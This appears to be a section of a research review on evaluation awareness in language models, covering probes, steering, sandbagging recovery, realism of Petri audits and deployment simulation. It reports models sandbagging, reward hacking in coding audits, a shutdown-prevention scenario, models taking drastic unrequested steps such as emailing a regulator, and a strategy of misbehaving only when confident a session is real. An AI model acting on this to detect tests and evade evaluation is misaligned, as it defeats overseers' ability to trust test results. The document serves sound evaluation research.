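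Differences in word frequency are a simpler explanation for the 14-billion-parameter model's result. By Manek's numbering, its best layer is the first of 48, and he records activations before that layer's attention step, which combines information from different tokens. Each token's activations therefore depend only on the token itself, so the average score is a weighted word count. Such a count can separate two datasets even if the model has no abstract representation of being in a test.

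Singh and Chaudhary asked models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. Among models below 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons given were about format or artificial-looking details. In the larger models, that share fell to about 60%, and the share about recognising a benchmark or inferring a prompt's purpose rose to about 35%. The models gave these explanations on request, so the explanations may not describe what determined the answers.

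Probes can also distinguish evaluation from deployment when a model's answers don't. Llama-3.2-1B had the highest probe AUROC in Manek's study, 0.873, but only 50.8% of its readable answers were correct. Li and colleagues treat classification on request as an upper bound on awareness, because a model that cannot recognise tests when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The bound fails if a model encodes the difference but can't or won't report it. However, a probe's success alone doesn't show that the model uses the information.

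### What models mention unprompted

Some models write in their reasoning that a prompt looks like a test. Researchers call this *verbalised* evaluation awareness. Li and colleagues cite a report by the evaluator Apollo Research that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of some test runs. Such remarks are better evidence of spontaneous recognition than answers to a direct question, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

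Heidari and colleagues tested whether the probe predicts such mentions. Six models each answered 1,000 prompts from the honesty benchmark three times, and another model scored the responses from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation). At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. The correlation between the probe's score and the awareness score was below 0.19 in absolute value for every model and layer.

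The correlations look small partly because the outcome is rare. Only 5.3% of responses from Qwen3-32B, the model with the highest correlation, scored above 0, so even a perfect ranking would give a correlation of only about 0.39. The observed 0.188 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74, or 0.26 if the sign is reversed. But the best random direction reached a correlation of 0.134, or an AUROC of about 0.67, so the probe added little.

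Training appears to affect verbalised awareness. Heidari and colleagues examined released versions of Olmo 3 from several stages of training. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of responses with any sign of awareness rose from 0.9% after initial training to 3.4% after training on example answers, and to 6.1% in the final reasoning version. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) also found a large increase in the final version, which its developers had trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

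### Steering

Steering tests whether a direction v affects what a model does. While the model generates text, the researcher adds αv to its activations. A positive α pushes the model towards one side of the probe and a negative α towards the other. If the model's behaviour changes, and random directions of the same length have no such effect, v plays a causal role in the behaviour.

Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards the evaluation side. At the most responsive layers, this raised the average awareness score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on the three-point scale. Steering the other way had little effect because the scores were already close to zero.

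Singh and Chaudhary tested ways to change a model's answer from "evaluation" to "deployment" on 200 prompts. Steering changed the answer on an average of 27% of the prompts, removing test-like wording had the same effect on 48%, and doing both did so on about 71%. The experiment measured how models classify prompts when asked, so it isn't evidence that they behave differently in tests.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to uncover sandbagging with steering. Llama-3.3-70B normally answered 58.6% of questions about dangerous knowledge correctly, but got 15.6% right when a prompt told it to underperform. Steering with the probe recovered less than 5% of that gap, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%.

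They also steered with *features*, directions that another network had extracted from the activations and that researchers had labeled. The best feature recovered 25% of the gap, but one for Japanese emoticons recovered 22%. An improvement after steering therefore doesn't show that the direction represents what its label describes.

Nayan and colleagues report stronger steering results. Steering Llama-3.1-8B at three layers together reduced the AUROC of its transcript classifications by up to 0.123, and raised or lowered the success rate of 200 harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. Steering along random directions had no such effects, and steering three other models at a single layer had little effect.

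However, steering the model towards "evaluation" made it less safe, and steering it towards "deployment" made it safer. We would expect the opposite from a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. The direction clearly influences behaviour, but may not do so through a belief about being tested.

Steering a model along a direction for evaluation awareness could change its refusals without changing its awareness, because that direction may overlap with one that controls refusal. Feng and colleagues investigated this possibility in the reasoning model QwQ-32B. They identified the individual neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences, then held 5,000 of these neurons at their average value for the other sentences.

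In QwQ-32B and three versions of Olmo 3, 12.6% to 51.8% of responses showed verbalised awareness, and this intervention reduced that to at most 1.4%. Holding random neurons fixed had little effect. In QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, even in responses that didn't mention a test. The loss of text about testing explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals.

To measure the overlap, the researchers left the part of the activations that lies along the refusal direction unchanged. If Δ is the change caused by the intervention and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, they applied

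Δ − (Δ · r)r

instead of Δ. Verbalised awareness stayed low, but about half of the lost refusals returned. About half of the fall in refusals therefore came from a direct effect on refusal. The rest could come from unspoken awareness or from other functions of the same neurons. A steering experiment that changes refusals can't by itself show that the model refused because it recognised a test.

### Acting on the difference

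A model may refuse more often in evaluations than in deployment simply because the evaluations contain more harmful requests. So to show that the model acts on the difference between evaluation and deployment, a tester has to compare its behaviour on the same requests with and without signs of a test.

Nayan and colleagues added different framings to 200 harmful requests and gave them to 35 models. With the original wording, the models complied with an average of 18.0% of the requests. The average was 13.2% when the prompt included a statement that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it included a statement that the situation was real.

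Mentioning a grader seems to make models behave better in tests than the original wording does, but they were one percentage point safer still when told that the situation was real. Both framings may simply have made the models more cautious. The comparison between "graded" and "real" is the most relevant to evaluation awareness, and its small difference is in the opposite direction from the usual concern that models behave better when they think they are being tested.

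The researchers also gave a small reasoning model 2,587 requests, framed once as real and once as hypothetical. Clear refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% in the hypothetical version, but compliance barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%. Most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. The model also remarked on being tested more often in the hypothetical version (3.9% compared with 1.7%). Hypothetical requests differ from real ones in other ways too, so this experiment doesn't isolate evaluation awareness either.

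A model that can recognise tests doesn't necessarily let such cues affect its behaviour. Nayan and colleagues found that the open models better at classifying transcripts tended to be less affected by how harmful requests were framed (correlation −0.79), and the relationship remained after they controlled for model size. Skill at classifying transcripts didn't correlate significantly with the probe's AUROC or with performance on Devbunova's prompts.

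An evaluator may be unable to rely on a result if the model often mentions being tested. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model for this reason. The evaluator did not need proof that the model had changed its behaviour, because being unable to rule that out was enough reason to decline.

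## Measuring how realistic an evaluation is

An evaluator who suspects that a model behaved well only because it recognised a test can try to make the test look more like real use. The evaluator then needs a measure of realism to know whether this worked. Researchers count how often models mention being tested. Because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, they also measure how often a judge mistakes an evaluation for deployment.

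### The realism win rate

Much of this work concerns Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic. In a Petri audit, one AI model (the auditor) works from a short written scenario. The auditor plays the user and makes up the output of any software tools, while the model under test (the target) responds.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) defines the realism win rate of a coding audit. An AI judge compares the audit's transcript side by side with each transcript in a deployment sample. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the audit as more realistic.

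The judge is wrong whenever the audit wins, so its accuracy is one minus the win rate, and the target for both is 50%. If the judge scores each transcript separately, this accuracy is an AUROC. By the formula in the section on AI-written text, a win rate w below 50% then implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 1 − √(2w). This minimum is 0.68 for a win rate of 5% and 0.23 for a win rate of 30%.

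When the average win rate is 50%, the minimum distance between audits and deployment transcripts is zero, but the actual distance may be larger. Suppose half of the audits look more realistic than any deployment transcript and the other half look less realistic than any. The average win rate is then 50%, but a judge who knew this pattern could recognise every audit. Evaluators should therefore check the win rates of individual audits as well as the average.

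### Rates above 50%

A win rate well above 50% means that the evaluations look more typical of real use than real use does. The two are still distinguishable, just as GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from people when judges picked it as the human in 73% of games.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, judge audits of itself. The win rate, the share of pairs in which Haiku mistook the audit for deployment, was 66% for ordinary Petri audits and 83% with a method that repeatedly revises the auditor's messages. They count this increase as a gain in realism. But if Haiku's verdicts were reversed, they would be right in those same percentages of pairs, so the method made the audits easier to tell from deployment.

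Haiku's verdicts need reversing, but Haiku does not reverse them itself, so for now its mistake makes it less likely to recognise these audits. The 83% is therefore good enough for an evaluator who worries only about Haiku gaming the tests. To predict its behaviour in deployment, an evaluator should still aim for 50%, because a model that mistakes real users for testers may behave better with them than it does in the audits.

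### Real materials for the auditor

A Petri auditor normally has to invent the target's system prompt (its standing instructions), its tools and any code it works on. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real examples instead. They tested this in five scenarios about *reward hacking*, or satisfying the letter of a task by cheating. The target had to fix a bug without changing the tests, but one of the tests was impossible to pass honestly.

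The researchers ran ten audits per scenario. Sonnet 4.5, a larger Anthropic model, was the auditor, the target and the judge. As the judge, it compared each audit with 25 sessions in which one of the researchers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With the real materials, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Criticism that the audits were "too clean" became much less common in the judge's reasoning, though mentions of inconsistencies in the tools' output increased slightly.

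The improved audits probably still differ detectably from the real sessions. If the two sources were identical, the win rate with 50 audits and 25 sessions would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so 32.8% is about 2.4 standard deviations below 50%. The true uncertainty is larger because the audits share five scenarios and one person produced all the real sessions.

Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits. This is only weak evidence that realism made no difference, because with 50 audits in each condition, and if the model cheated about half the time, only a change of roughly 20 percentage points or more would be significant. Kissane and colleagues add that models might change their behaviour only when they are at least 99% sure which situation they are in, and these audits were far from realistic enough for that.

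### Suspicious tasks

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a model might suspect it is being tested. *Environment-driven* suspicion comes from a poor simulation, such as implausible tool output. *Task-driven* suspicion comes from the task itself, such as one that gives the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research.

To separate the two, they took ordinary tasks from their institute's own use of Claude Code and recreated them in a simulation closely modelled on it. When models compared these recreations with the original sessions, most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the same simulation included opportunities for sabotage, every model found the transcripts more test-like than real sessions, often citing the high stakes.

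Kissane and colleagues found the same limit with a scenario in which the target learns that a newer model will replace it and has a chance to prevent the shutdown. The win rate was near zero even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding real materials to the new version raised it only to 19.3%.

Real conversations can arouse the same suspicion. The deployment sample for the shutdown scenario contained ten Claude Code sessions and twenty chats from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Ten of the chats involved misuse or harmful requests, and the other ten involved users in unusual or vulnerable situations. When Sonnet 4.5 compared these transcripts with each other, it judged the harmful chats least realistic and the coding sessions most realistic. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias.

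The choice of deployment sample can therefore determine the result. Suppose a judge always ranks harmful conversations as less realistic than harmless ones, and a harmful evaluation is identical to real harmful chats. Its win rate would be 50% against harmful chats, 0% against harmless ones, and about 17% against a sample in which one third of the chats are harmful. The 19.3% for the shutdown scenario is hard to interpret because it may reflect the judge's general tendency to rank harmful or strange situations as less realistic, more than any flaw in the simulation.

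Choosing deployment transcripts on the same subject as the evaluation can remove an unwanted difference between the two samples, but for a scenario like the shutdown, there may be no real transcripts to choose from.

A chance to sabotage safety research can be a good reason to suspect that a session is a test. Suppose half of all tests offer such a chance, only one real session in 100,000 does, and a model handles 1,000 real sessions for every test. A session that offers one is then 50 times as likely to be a test as to be real.

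This doesn't necessarily invalidate the test. Souly and colleagues point out that if evaluation and deployment contain the same mix of tasks, the tasks will arouse the same suspicion in both. Even when the mix differs, a model that behaves well because it suspects a test should also behave well in the rare real case, provided nothing else distinguishes the two. But this could change if models start doing such work routinely. If one real session in 100 offered a chance of sabotage, a session with such a chance would be 20 times as likely to be real as to be a test, and the earlier results might no longer apply.

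### Order effects and single scores

The win rate also depends on how the judge sees the transcripts. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 and the more capable Opus 4.5 compared ten real technical conversations from WildChat with ten Petri audits about shutdown or tampering with oversight. Each judge saw every pair three times in each order.

Both judges were more likely to pick an audit as more realistic when it came second. The order changed the audit's win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points for Sonnet 4.5 and by 7 to 9 for Opus 4.5. Always putting the audit second would therefore overstate its realism.

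Using both orders equally often removes most of this bias. For example, if an audit wins 20% of the time in first place and 60% in second place, the average is 40%. If the judge's impressions follow bell curves and position only shifts them, the win rate without the shift would be about 38%.

A second discrepancy remained after this correction. The same judges also rated each transcript on its own from 0 to 10, again three times. No audit had a higher average rating than any real conversation, which predicts a win rate of 0%. But when the judges compared transcripts in pairs, the audits won between 4.4% and 7% of the time with Opus 4.5 as the judge, and between 28% and 45% with Sonnet 4.5.

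Averaging three ratings reduces random error, which may explain part of the gap. But Sonnet 4.5's own ratings separated the two collections completely, so its win rates of up to 45% cannot mean that the audits were nearly indistinguishable from real use. Some of that separation may be unrelated to realism. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the judge could have recognised an older model's style.

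Single ratings have drawbacks too. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real Claude Code sessions as tests, and that its ratings clustered around a few values. Computing an AUROC from the ratings avoids the first problem, because AUROC depends only on whether audits score lower than real sessions, but the clustering still produces many ties.

The large gap between the two judges shows that a judge may fail to tell the transcripts apart only because it is weak. To test whether the transcripts differ at all, an evaluator should rely on the judge with the lowest win rate after balancing the order. To test whether a particular model could recognise its own tests, the evaluator should use that model as the judge and ask it in more than one way.

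### Filters, generated messages and more computation

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and requests a rewrite if it looks implausible. The developers also added more concrete detail to the scenarios. On Claude models, the median reduction in stated suspicion of being tested was 37.2% with the classifier, 21.7% with the new scenarios, and 47.3% with both.

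Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar, but several models took drastic action on their own initiative less often. Anthropic suggests that some of them missed the opportunity, because the more realistic audits introduced it later and surrounded it with routine material. A model can therefore misbehave less in a more realistic test without being any safer.

Another approach is to improve the simulated user's messages. In an experiment with audits of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), researchers gave the auditor a tool that wrote messages by imitating real ones from WildChat. The win rate for the first message alone rose from 23% to 47%, but whole transcripts became no more realistic. The judge still detected the harmful subject and the unusually tidy way the conversations developed.

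Ahlqvist and colleagues use more computation on each of the auditor's actions, in a method called critique refinement. A copy of the target criticises a proposed action, the auditor revises it, and the copy chooses the version that looks more like deployment. The table shows the results when the auditor developed four versions of each action in parallel, each with two rounds of criticism.

| Target and judge | Win rate, ordinary audits | Win rate, critique refinement | Change in concerning behaviour |
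|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

All these rates are far below 50%. As the actions became more realistic, the audits also drifted away from their assigned scenarios, especially with GPT-5.5, whose criticism mentioned the purpose of the audit in only about 9% of cases. The gains in realism persisted when the researchers counted only the audits that had stayed close to their scenarios.

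Choosing the most realistic audit from several attempts raises the selection problem described in the section on sandbagging. For Sonnet 4.6, the audits with the highest win rates averaged 25.8% on the comparisons used to choose them, but 17.6% on other comparisons.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the target inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, so that the auditor controlled only the user's messages and the tools' output. In coding scenarios, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. Finally, they recreated 50 real sessions from their first messages, which removes suspicion caused by the task itself. With either method alone, the win rate stayed below 20% for both models, so much of the remaining difference must come from the simulation.

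### Simulating deployment from real conversations

An evaluator can start from real conversations instead of making invented ones more realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) do this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release.

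To measure evaluation awareness, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether its own transcripts came from evaluations. Its answer was yes for 5.38% of real conversations, 5.12% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of every kind of traditional evaluation. With more than 200,000 real and 200,000 simulated transcripts, the 0.26-point gap between them is about four standard errors, which is statistically significant but far too small to matter for most purposes.

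Similar rates don't show that the real and simulated conversations are indistinguishable. GPT-5.2 was checking for evaluations in general, and a classifier trained to separate these two groups might find other differences. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a comparable check by counting how often the Beam model mentions being tested. The model did so about as often in safety evaluations as on deployment prompts, except on jailbreak tests. The developers expected more such remarks there, since the model sometimes points out that the user is attempting a jailbreak.

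Coding agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues simulated internal coding sessions at OpenAI by having a model imitate the tools' output. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past output and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw the opening of a session, followed by the real and simulated continuations in random order. The judge chose the simulated continuation over the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with all of them.

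That is almost exactly the target, and the comparison was demanding because both continuations had the same task and history. But the researchers had revised the simulator over eight rounds to raise its win rate against this kind of judge. They also strengthened the judge along the way, which makes the result more convincing, but a different judge might still find a difference.

The method's main advantage is that evaluators can check its forecasts against what happens after release. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. A set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had failed predicted the direction correctly in 7 of those cases.

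For GPT-5.4, however, its forecasts of exact rates were no better on average than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked.

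Researchers outside OpenAI can apply the method to WildChat. The typical forecast from WildChat was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 from recent private data.

A simulation based on past conversations is likely to miss rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Past conversations also cannot show how a model will behave when users give it new kinds of work. Evaluators still need invented scenarios for these cases, but those are the scenarios that models most easily recognise as tests.

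### How close an evaluation has to be

A test can be informative even if a model can recognise it. According to *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), most safety testing assumes that a model acts in equivalent or sufficiently similar ways in evaluation and deployment. Indistinguishable transcripts would guarantee this, but so would a model that can tell the two apart and behaves the same way in both.

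Evaluators could instead measure the behaviour directly. Nayan and colleagues define a "safety validity gap" as the absolute difference in a safety measure, such as the refusal rate, between two contexts that match in meaning but differ in how much they resemble a test. An evaluator could then use an equivalence test to show that the gap is smaller than a chosen margin. If a model misbehaves 5% of the time in both contexts, showing that the rates differ by less than 2 percentage points takes about 2,000 runs in each context.

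A small gap in behaviour between two contexts is reassuring only if the model took one of them for real use. If it recognised both as tests, or was unsure about both, it could behave the same way in each and differently in deployment. Evaluators therefore need some evidence of realism even when they measure behaviour.

A large gap is ambiguous too. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest in an appendix that evaluation awareness may have hidden misaligned tendencies in Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, because both models showed more concerning behaviour when the audits became more realistic. But their own analysis of audits of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 points to a different cause. The revised audits made less blatant requests and built up to them more gradually, and the Claude models were more willing to comply. GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour had mostly been drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator,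 in response to crude scenarios that the revised audits left out.

The forum post *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* argues that a misaligned model could pass tests without recognising them, by behaving well by default and misbehaving only when it is confident that a situation is real. An average win rate near 50% offers little protection against this strategy. Suppose 2% of real sessions are unmistakably real and the other 98% look exactly like the tests. The win rate would be 49%, but a model that misbehaved only in the unmistakable sessions would pass every test.

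A small sample of real sessions would probably miss the problem too, since 25 sessions would include none of the unmistakable ones about 60% of the time. A better measure is the share of real sessions that a judge can identify while almost never mistaking a test for real use. This is the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, with real sessions as the positive class. Estimating it takes hundreds of tests and a large, varied collection of real sessions, which usually only the developer has.

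A commenter on the post questions whether the distinction between tests and deployment will stay so clear. Developers increasingly build evaluations from real sessions and monitor models in real use, so even a model certain it has been deployed may expect to be caught if it misbehaves.
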